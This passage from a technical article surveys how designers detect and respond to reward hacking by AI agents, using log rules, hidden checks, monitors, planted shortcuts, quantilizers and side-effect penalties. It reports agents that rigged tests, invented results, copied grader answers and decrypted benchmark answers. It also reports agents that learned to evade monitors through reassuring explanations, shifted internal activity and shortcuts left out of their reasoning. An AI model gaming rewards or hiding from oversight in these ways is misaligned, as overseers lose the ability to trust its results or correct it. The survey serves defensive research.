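| Before training | 34% | 65% |
| Trained to copy the right choice | 63% | 52% |
| Trained to copy reasoning and choice | 70% | 56% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78% | 79% |

Both judges that learned by copying improved greatly on the kinds of tasks they had trained on and got worse on the others. A designer who tested them only on familiar tools would have approved a judge that scored close to 50 percent on new ones, which is what guessing would give. Reinforcement learning avoided this problem, though the comparison covers only one small model and two new collections.

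Whole records of tool use are harder to judge than single steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked reward models and language-model judges to pick the better complete record in each of 1,171 pairs. The best judge averaged 70 percent accuracy. Several judges did worse than guessing when the material ran beyond 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words. On the 51 pairs where the agent should have refused a harmful request, reward models that give a single score got between 49 and 59 percent, but with so few pairs, chance alone could explain that whole range.

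All three studies measured how often judges were right, but none checked whether judges disagreed more, or were less confident, when they were wrong. A designer would need to know that before relying on disagreement as a warning. In the errors that Wang and colleagues describe, judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that simply answered, apparently because more activity looked more helpful. Judges who shared that habit would agree with each other, so disagreement wouldn't reveal the error.

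### Which weaknesses a designer can repair

If all four reward models score test editing at about 0.95, the standard deviation of their scores is tiny and the action beats every other. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that adding models doesn't help here. As the number of models $n$ grows, the result of training on their average approaches that of training on their common tendency, with the difference shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging therefore reduces errors peculiar to one model but not errors the models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that developers often build the models in a group from the same base model, which makes shared errors likely.

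Training also magnifies such errors. In their setting, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to its original behaviour, and raising an action's score by $x$ multiplies its odds by $e^{x/\lambda}$. If every model scores test editing 0.3 too high and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds of editing the tests are about 20 times as high as they should be after training.

A designer can reduce shared errors by using different base models and different sources of examples, and can remove known errors by adding labelled examples of the exploit. Neither method helps with an error that every available model makes and nobody has noticed.

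In other cases the reward models never receive the information they need. A model that reads only the final program and the test report can't distinguish an honest pass from an edited one, so it can't be more uncertain about the edited one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, in which the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. If no weighted sum of the three colours is close to what the designer wants, the true reward isn't among the candidates.

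This is often easy to repair once someone notices it. The designer can give the reward models the record of tool calls and a comparison of the test file before and after the run. Judges do badly on very long records, so it is probably better to supply only the changes to files, permissions and network connections. The lava experiment also suggests keeping the raw details, because a summary that sorts every action into an existing category would hide a new kind of action. The reward models would still miss any effect that leaves no trace in the logs.

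A pass/fail program doesn't show how uncertain its result is. It returns 1.0 for edited tests, and running it again gives the same answer, so the designer has to measure uncertainty another way. One option is the independent measure that a designer already needs for testing new tools, such as a second set of tests that the agent can't reach. Another is to follow the logic of inverse reward design and list every file, tool and service that agents used in the runs the designer reviewed. The reward hasn't been tested on anything outside the list, so the system can withhold it until someone has checked the run. This catches the first edit to a test file, but it misses a new use of something already on the list, such as the software server that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

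Before relying on these alarms, a designer should check that they respond to harm and not just to novelty. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the effects of their actions, recommends comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar situations with uncertainty just before a safety violation. A driving system might be unsure about an odd-looking building but confident about a braking distance it has got wrong. For the coding agent, the designer could train the reward models without any examples of test editing, then compare how much they disagree about edited tests with how much they disagree about a new but harmless tool. The alarm can't separate the two if the models disagree no more about edited tests than about the harmless tool, and it would miss test editing if they disagree no more about it than about an ordinary patch.

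## Detecting uncovered actions from the agent's behaviour

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an action that is missing from their inputs, so a designer can also check what the agent did, such as which commands it ran and which files it changed. The detectors that need the least compute apply a few fixed rules, while those that need the most have another language model read the whole record.

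### Rules for the action log

A log rule flags any action by the agent that uses a file, command or service not on a permitted list. For the coding agent, one rule could flag every write to the test file. It would correctly flag both rigging the tests and adding useful ones, since both actions are uncovered.

Thaman's benchmark of office-style jobs relies on rules like this. It records every command with its exit code and running time, every file the agent reads or writes, and every attempt to reach a forbidden location. It also compares protected files, such as grading scripts, before and after the run. The rules sort suspect events into six categories:

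- taking answers from files that aren't part of the task
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping or forging steps
- exploiting a weak check of the output's format
- tailoring a solution to the visible test cases
- trying to crash the grader

Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, all in borderline cases where the agent had listed a directory without using what it found. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, but with only 50 checked, the rules could still have missed exploits in up to about 5.8 percent of unflagged runs, at 95 percent confidence. The exploit rate in the unprotected workspace was 6.5 percent, so in that worst case the rules would have caught only a little over half of all exploits there. The true share is probably much higher.

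Rules applied to the agent's logs miss new uses of permitted files and tools. For example, the coding agent can tailor its program to the visible tests while editing only the file it is supposed to edit.

### Recomputing the result

A hidden check of the result, like the one a designer needs for testing new tools, can catch some of these cases. Thaman's grader, for example, uses data the agent never sees.

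In one job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model in five steps and report how well the model performed. The agent read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented but plausible figures, and passed every visible check. A hidden check caught the deception by recomputing the figures. The designer didn't need to anticipate the trick, because the hidden check would fail any submission whose figures were wrong.

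Recomputing a result can't show that the agent obtained a correct answer improperly, as when o3 copied the grader's precomputed answers. It also misses side effects, such as a deleted database. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploits separately. A mismatch between the recomputed result and the agent's isn't proof of an uncovered action, since honest agents make mistakes. It is more suspicious when the same work passed the visible checks.

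Hidden checks may also affect how often agents try to cheat. When Thaman linked steps into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent couldn't verify, and Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive at that point. Longer chains also offer more chances to cheat, but that alone wouldn't explain why the rates levelled off at six and seven steps.

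### Comparing the agent with a trusted policy

A designer who cannot recompute the result may still have an older or smaller agent whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. Pan and colleagues tested whether they could detect reward hacking by measuring the distance between a trusted agent's policy and a new agent's policy.

They let the new agent act and, at regular intervals, compared its probability of choosing each action with the trusted policy's probabilities in the same situation. One of their measures is based on the Hellinger distance. If $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action $a$, it is

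$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

The result is 0 if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two.

Suppose the new agent uses a new tool with probability $p$ and otherwise chooses as the trusted policy does. The trusted policy never uses the tool, so the distance reduces to $1 - \sqrt{1-p}$. The distance is 0.45 when $p$ is 70 percent, but only 0.005 when $p$ is 1 percent. It is the same whether the agent uses the tool to rig the tests or to add useful ones.

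Pan and colleagues summarised the distances from a run as either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). If an agent departs completely from the trusted policy at one step in 100 and matches it at the others, the mean is 0.01 but the range is 1. If it differs by 0.5 at every step, the mean is 0.5 but the range is zero.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

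| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed used instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

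Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and the best detector for the pandemic task was among the worst for some traffic tasks. A designer who doesn't yet know what the agent will do wrong therefore can't tell which detector to use.

The individual scores are also imprecise. The pandemic task had only 13 policies, 6 of them problematic, so its scores come from 42 pairs of one problematic policy and one other policy. Changing the detector's rating of a single policy could move a score by up to 17 percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by hand, and the test excluded ambiguous ones, which probably made it easier than real monitoring.

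### Planting shortcuts with known answers

To measure how often a detector is right, a designer needs runs where it is known what the agent did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) provides such runs by planting shortcuts in text-based games. The agent can explore a mock file system while it plays, and a program records each time the agent takes a planted shortcut, without a human reviewer or language-model judge.

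The shortcuts take four forms. In some single-player games, a hidden file contains the solution, and in others the source code has a bug the agent can exploit. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Twelve language models played 21 games in sets of three, and the table gives the share of sets in which they took a shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Average over 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
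|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

A model that resists one shortcut may still take another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28 percent of sets. In a separate experiment, five models generally took more shortcuts in harder games. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

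In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. They often took several games to find the hidden solution, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again. Tests that restart the agent after every task can miss this, and a reviewer who confirms one alarm should check everything the agent did afterwards.

The program detects only planted shortcuts, and it can flag an agent that opened the solution file but never used it. Planted shortcuts are perhaps most useful for testing other detectors. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 planted shortcuts, its catch rate on similar ones is probably between 68 and 99 percent. In these games, a shortcut that wins still earns the normal reward. That is harmless when testing a finished model, but during training it will teach the agent to look for shortcuts, so a designer who plants them at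 that stage should withhold the reward.

### Models that read actions and reasoning

A language model can review a record without a list of forbidden actions. This is more flexible than log rules, but it costs more and depends on what the record contains. In Thaman's tests, agents that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits, often describing the exploit as a way to save time. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28 percent.

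Some changes also can't be seen in any single record. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria. They deliberately made the reward flawed by adding a bonus to the normal score of any answer that contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of itself. Because they knew both the score and the bonus, they could work out when hacking began. They took the start of hacking to be the first training step at which two measures both passed set thresholds: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature.

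Reward hacking appeared in six of eight training runs. The researchers then gave several detectors the prompts, answers, scores and criteria, but not the bonus. Their own detector, a language-model agent, compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the shortcut is, and counts how often it occurs. It then narrows down the training step at which the shortcut became common. A simpler monitor judges each piece of written reasoning separately.

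| Training task and rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Agent comparing the whole log | Monitor judging each piece separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Following instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health advice, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Health advice, particular words | 91 | 86 | missed |
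| Health advice, tone | 68 | 75 | missed |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, with most of that error coming from one run where the shortcut spread slowly. The simpler monitor missed half the runs, and showing it the scores as well didn't help. A polite phrase looks harmless in one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer contains it. However, all six runs in this comparison contained hacking with a single planted flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

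Wang and colleagues' results also suggest looking first at rewarded features that good answers already tend to contain. Hacking began much sooner with these features, because training reinforced them along with the good work. It began late in both self-praise runs, where self-praise was at first less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

### When alarms feed back into training

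A designer with a working detector may want to subtract reward whenever it fires. The agent can then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by making it harder to detect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this by training a small language model on programming tasks in which it could overwrite the tests. They monitored it with either a larger language model that read its finished answers or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Whichever monitor they used to subtract reward, most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

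Wong and colleagues simulated other monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 90 or even 70 percent of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, so low accuracy before training wasn't the main problem.

The rewards help explain the difference. A passing program earned 3.0, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and an alarm cost 3.0. If a monitor catches 90 percent of cheating, cheating earns on average

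$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8.$$

Suppose an honest attempt always compiles, succeeds 35 percent of the time and sets off a false alarm 10 percent of the time. It earns

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25,$$

so honesty pays better. Cheating pays better only if the catch rate falls below 75 percent. An agent can't lower the catch rate of a monitor whose errors are random. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, and an agent that learns to cheat in a way the monitor usually misses can earn nearly the full 3.5.

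Easier problems help for the same reason. If honest attempts succeeded 60 percent of the time, their average reward would be 2.0, and cheating would earn a higher reward only if the monitor caught less than half of it. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into the training data, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100 to 60 percent.

The agents learned to exploit each monitor's weaknesses. The larger language model was less likely to flag cheating that came with a reassuring explanation, and such explanations became more common when agents lost reward when it flagged them. With the probe, agents first cheated in ways it had missed from the start. Later, their internal activity shifted so that the probe fired less on the same behaviour.

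Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but put more pressure on agents to evade the monitor. Under the strongest penalties, which increased with the monitor's suspicion score, agents in 40 percent of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the shift in internal activity, but agents still cheated in ways the probe had never recognised. Dropping flagged attempts did not help when the monitor was a language model.

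They then combined a more sensitive alarm, easier problems and a stronger language model as the monitor, and tested this on a task in which agents wrote short biographies. Hacking fell by about 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, but a similar redesign with a probe reduced it by only 9 points. All these experiments trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers, so larger models may evade monitors in other ways.

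Penalties can also change what an agent writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

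If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number rose by the same 26 percent, the total would reach 126, while the number the model mentioned in its reasoning would fall from 89 to 80. A designer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see an improvement of about 10 percent while the problem got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The model was not a production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

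### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that nobody trains against can overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an uncovered action, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900. It raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs contain an uncovered action, and the detector flags a share $c$ of those runs and a share $f$ of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

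$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)f}.$$

When uncovered actions are rare, false alarms matter more than misses. Catching all 100 uncovered actions would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17 percent, while reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| Other runs wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
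| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If only 10 runs in 10,000 contained an uncovered action, the original detector would raise about 508 alarms, and 9 would be real.

A published error rate can be easy to misread. Thaman describes 3 wrong flags out of 50 as a 6 percent false-positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest runs that were flagged. If the rules flag 650 of 10,000 runs and 6 percent of those flags are wrong, then 39 of roughly 9,400 honest runs are flagged, or about 0.4 percent. A designer who thought 6 percent of honest runs would be flagged would expect more than 500 wrong flags.

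The best threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors in training, even if they raise more false alarms. A false alarm wastes one attempt if the system just drops flagged attempts, but if a person spends 15 minutes on each alarm, 585 alarms take about 146 hours.

### Combining detectors and recording alarms

A second detector can reduce false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it also catches 90 percent of uncovered actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of other runs. Reviewing only the runs that both detectors flag leaves 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so roughly three quarters are real, but it misses 9 more uncovered actions than using one detector alone. Reviewing every run that either detector flags catches 99 of the 100 but produces about 965 false alarms.

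Two language models used as detectors may not be independent enough to catch each other's misses. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the monitor used in training became 43 percent less accurate as agents learned to evade it, and three language models that had played no part in the training became 30 to 34 percent less accurate on the same answers. Designers should therefore combine detectors that use different evidence. For example, a log rule flagged o3 for copying the answer file although its result was correct, and the hidden recomputation exposed DeepSeek-R1-Zero's invented figures although they had passed the visible checks.

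It is reasonable to apply log rules and recomputation to every run, since both use few resources once built. A language model can then read the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. People should review some of that sample too, because it is the only direct evidence of what all the detectors miss. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, one alarm should be enough to involve a person.

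At least one detector should have no influence on the reward. If a monitor used in training flags less cheating, but recomputing the results still turns up as many false ones as before, the agent is probably evading the monitor. Repeating the test with planted shortcuts during training can also show that the monitor is catching a smaller share of the cheating.

Each alarm needs enough detail for a reviewer to judge the action without investigating it from the beginning. Wang and colleagues' detector reports the training step at which the behaviour began, examples of it, and the reasons for choosing that step. For an agent with tools, the designer should also save the exact commands and file changes. An alarm about the coding agent might contain the following entries.

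| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and training step | Run 4,112, step 310 |
| Action | Rewrote the test file after eight tests had passed and twelve had failed |
| Reason for the alarm | The test file isn't on the list of files the agent may change |
| Evidence | The command, with copies of the file before and after |
| Reward and independent result | Reward 1.0, but only 8 of 20 hidden tests pass |
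| Earlier cases | First appeared at step 296, with three more since |
| Use in training | Held back until someone has reviewed it |

The action entry records what the agent did without labelling it as cheating, because the same rule fires when the agent adds good tests. In that case, the copies of the file would contain the new tests, and the hidden tests would still pass as often as before.

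## Deciding what to do with an uncovered action

A reviewer can learn from a good alarm what the agent did, but must still judge whether the designer would want it to happen again. That judgment can be hard even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### The airline booking

τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests whether a model can serve customers while following a company's written rules. In one part the model works for an airline that forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expects it to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in higher cabins change flights. It therefore upgraded the customer first and changed the flight afterwards. In other cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The benchmark marked both routes as failures.

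*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, by the model's developer, Anthropic, calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that similar cleverness in other settings could count as reward hacking. Anthropic is more doubtful in the model's system card, a technical report on its testing, where it writes that the model followed the letter of the rules but not their apparent intent.

Whether an uncovered action is acceptable depends on the purpose of the rule. If the airline wants passengers to pay more for flexibility, a passenger who pays for the upgrade has done what the airline wanted. If the passenger can then return to basic economy and get the difference back, the airline has provided the flexibility for free. Anthropic closed this gap in the rules by rewording them to state that they were meant to prevent any route to a change, and the model stopped looking for one.

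### Telling invention from abuse

A reviewer can ask the same few questions about any uncovered action. The table applies them to the airline booking and to two things the coding agent might do.

| Question | Upgrading to change a flight | Editing the tests to pass | Adding tests that expose bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the intended result improve on an independent measure? | For the customer, yes | No | Yes |
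| Would the action be worth taking if nobody scored it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it use only access that someone meant to give? | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent may add tests |
| Does anyone lose something they didn't agree to give up? | Depends on the fares | Yes, the users | No |
| Would it still be acceptable if every agent did it? | Depends on the rule's purpose | No | Yes |

The second question quickly identifies many abuses. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a model that decrypted a benchmark's answers, which would have been pointless without a score to gain. But an action can pass the second question and fail the next. The OpenAI agent that took control of its browser's machine gave the post the time its task required, but the way it did so is objectionable.

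If the action is wanted, the designer should keep it and correct the reward. The coding agent currently loses reward when it adds tests that fail. The designer could score it on the original tests and give extra credit for each new test that exposes a real bug. The credit should cover only bugs that existed before the agent started work, because otherwise the agent could earn it by creating bugs and then finding them.

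### Removing the action

When the answers point to abuse, the simplest response is to make the action impossible. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to fix bugs that someone had introduced into software projects. The agent sometimes fetched the original code instead of working out a repair. It found the code in the project's version history, downloaded it from GitHub with `wget` or `curl`, got it through the package installer `pip`, or wrote a Python program to download it.

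He and colleagues disabled the version-control commands, hid the history folder, and blocked all network connections except those to approved services. The network block closed three of the four routes at once. Banning `wget` and `curl` would have left `pip` and Python available, so it is better to remove the access that several shortcuts share than to ban the command an agent used.

With these limits in place, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software bugs, from 41.8 to 56.4 percent, so the agent could evidently still learn without the shortcuts. He and colleagues report no comparison run with the shortcuts available, so the result doesn't show how much the limits helped.

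Removing an action also removes its legitimate uses. Programmers consult a project's history to find out when a bug appeared, and they install packages they need. An agent trained without these abilities may use them badly if it gets them after release. He and his colleagues otherwise try to train agents in the same software that will run them later, and removing actions makes the two differ.

The agent may also move to the nearest remaining shortcut. It has a reason to whenever a shortcut still earns more reward than doing the task as intended. If the coding agent can no longer edit the tests but can write a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers, it can still earn 1.0 instead of 0.9. OpenAI's agents, for example, soon replaced their first message board. But Thaman's four changes to the workspace removed most exploits with hardly any loss of success, so agents don't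 always find a substitute.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that ad hoc patches are insufficient. This is a fair criticism of patches that forbid one command, but less convincing for those that block a whole kind of access. He and colleagues don't measure whether their agents found other shortcuts, though a designer could do so fairly easily. Suppose the reward and the independent result disagree in 10 percent of runs, and one shortcut accounts for 8 of those 10 points. If closing it has no other effect, disagreement should fall to 2 percent. If disagreement is still 9 percent after further training, new shortcuts have added back 7 of the 8 points.

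### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A designer who can't list the bad actions can limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed one such agent, called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top share $q$ of the distribution.

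If the base distribution gives an action probability $b(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

$$\frac{b(a)}{q}.$$

With $q$ at 1 percent, a quantilizer can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if an action's hidden harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

Suppose that under its base distribution, the coding agent repairs the program in 20 percent of runs, writes the partial patch in 50 percent, edits the tests in one in 10,000, and leaves the program alone in the rest.

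| Picks from | Edits the tests | Repairs the program | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution | 0.01% | 20% | 0.625 |
| Top 50% | 0.02% | 40% | 0.750 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.900 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 99% | 0.895 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0% | 0.400 |

A moderate $q$ gives nearly all of the benefit here, but the choice of $q$ depends on how common the exploit already is, which the designer may not know. If cheating scored highest and made up about 1.2 percent of the base distribution, the same share as in Countdown-Code's worked examples, an agent picking from the top 1 percent would always cheat.

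*When to use quantilization* states the method's assumption that a designer may forget to penalise some failures, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves. This is plausible when the base distribution comes from careful people, and less so when it comes from an earlier model whose behaviour nobody has checked.

Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Long tasks have a similar problem, because the limit on how much more likely the agent can make an action than the base distribution does multiplies with each step. If an exploit takes two steps and the base distribution takes each of them 1 percent of the time, it happens once in 10,000 runs. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent at each step could do it every time. Ranking whole runs instead of single steps restores the limit of 100 times, but the designer then needs to sample about 100 complete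 runs to get one in the top 1 percent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes quantilizers among methods that rely on the intuition that an agent has to optimise harder to find a reward hack than to find the desired behaviour. This is often true, but sometimes the hack is easier, as when o3 copied the grader's answers.

### A penalty for leaving trusted behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a similar idea to training. Almost every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but Laidlaw and colleagues only require a reasonable proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations a trusted base policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

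Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the visit counts of policy $\pi$, scaled to add up to 1, and let $\pi_0$ be the base policy. The distance between the two policies is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

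where each $J$ is now an average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. A gain on the proxy therefore guarantees a true gain as long as it exceeds the penalty for distance. This suggests training the agent to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

With the coding agent's base distribution from the last table, the correlation is about 0.99. The penalty has these effects on policies that always do the same thing:

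| Policy | Proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | Proxy reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Always repairs | 0.90 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Always edits the tests | 1.00 | 9,999 | −1.54 |

The best policy of all under this penalty repairs the program nearly every time and edits the tests in about 0.13 percent of runs.

Chatbot developers commonly use a different penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more frequent an action has become. If the agent always edits the tests, that action becomes 10,000 times as frequent, which gives a KL divergence of 9.2 and a $\chi^2$ of 9,999.

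Comparing choices one at a time can also miss changes that build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Visit counts reflect this difference because they include the situations an agent reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison on tasks from Pan and colleagues. The table gives true rewards, and numbers closer to zero are better. Both penalties use $\chi^2$.

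| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visit counts prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. It achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about a ninth in the pandemic task, where the best behaviour was apparently far from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best, but a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

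For uncovered actions, the theorem's most important limit is that it applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent against the worst reward that fits the known correlation, and get better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. But they note that the correlation doesn't constrain the reward for actions the base policy never takes, so the worst case for those actions is arbitrarily bad.

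If the base policy has never used a new tool, these methods can't distinguish a good use from a bad one. A quantilizer never uses the tool, because it can only multiply an action's base probability by a limited factor, such as 100, and the tool's base probability is zero. The designer has to review some uses of the tool and add the good ones to the base behaviour before these methods can handle it.

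### Penalising side effects

A designer may care less about how unusual an action is than about what it makes impossible afterwards. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes its parts, which give this reward:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

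Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The goals needn't resemble what the designer wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led to cautious and effective behaviour.

Relative reachability, a related method, penalises the agent for each state of the world that has become harder to reach than it would be if the agent had done nothing. The two methods can be compared on three actions that a coding agent might take, with $\lambda = 1$ and three other goals.

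| Action | Achievable on the three goals | Attainable utility penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | None |
| Deletes a database | 2, 5, 10 | 0.43 | Yes, for states it can't restore |
| Takes administrator rights | 16, 15, 10 | 0.37 | None |
| Edits the tests but keeps a copy | 10, 10, 9.7 | 0.01 | Almost none |

Relative reachability doesn't penalize gaining the administrator rights because it counts only losses. It also needs a way to compare huge numbers of states, and if it weighs them equally, losing a customer's records matters no more than losing temporary files. Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well as losses, so it discourages an agent from taking control it doesn't need. But it also discourages useful gains, such as installing a tool that the job requires. The designer also has to estimate every $Q_i$.

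Neither method stops the coding agent from editing its tests. The edit is easy to undo and barely affects anything else, so the agent receives a penalty of only 0.01 against a reward of 0.1. The designer can use side-effect penalties to protect databases and permissions but needs another method to protect the score.

The direct evidence is also limited. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* found that its method compared favourably with a reachability method, but the tests used small grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the approach to other ways of scoring an action and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent works, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A rate of 1 percent still allows 100 bad outcomes in 10,000 actions, and one of them could be a deleted database, so the guarantee suits mistakes that people can repair.

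### Asking before acting

If a mistake can't be undone, the agent can ask someone before it acts. It has to ask fewer questions if each answer also helps settle other cases.

Suppose an agent deletes old files, and deletion is safe only when nobody has opened a file for a certain number of days. A mentor knows the number, but the agent doesn't, so it asks the mentor about the first file and remembers the answer. Once the mentor has allowed it to delete a file unopened for 200 days and stopped it from deleting one unopened for 50, the agent needs to ask only about files unopened for between 50 and 200 days.

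If the files arrive in random order, the agent asks about file number $t$ only when that file is the closest so far to the cut-off on its own side. The chance of this is at most $2/t$, so the expected number of questions about $T$ files is at most

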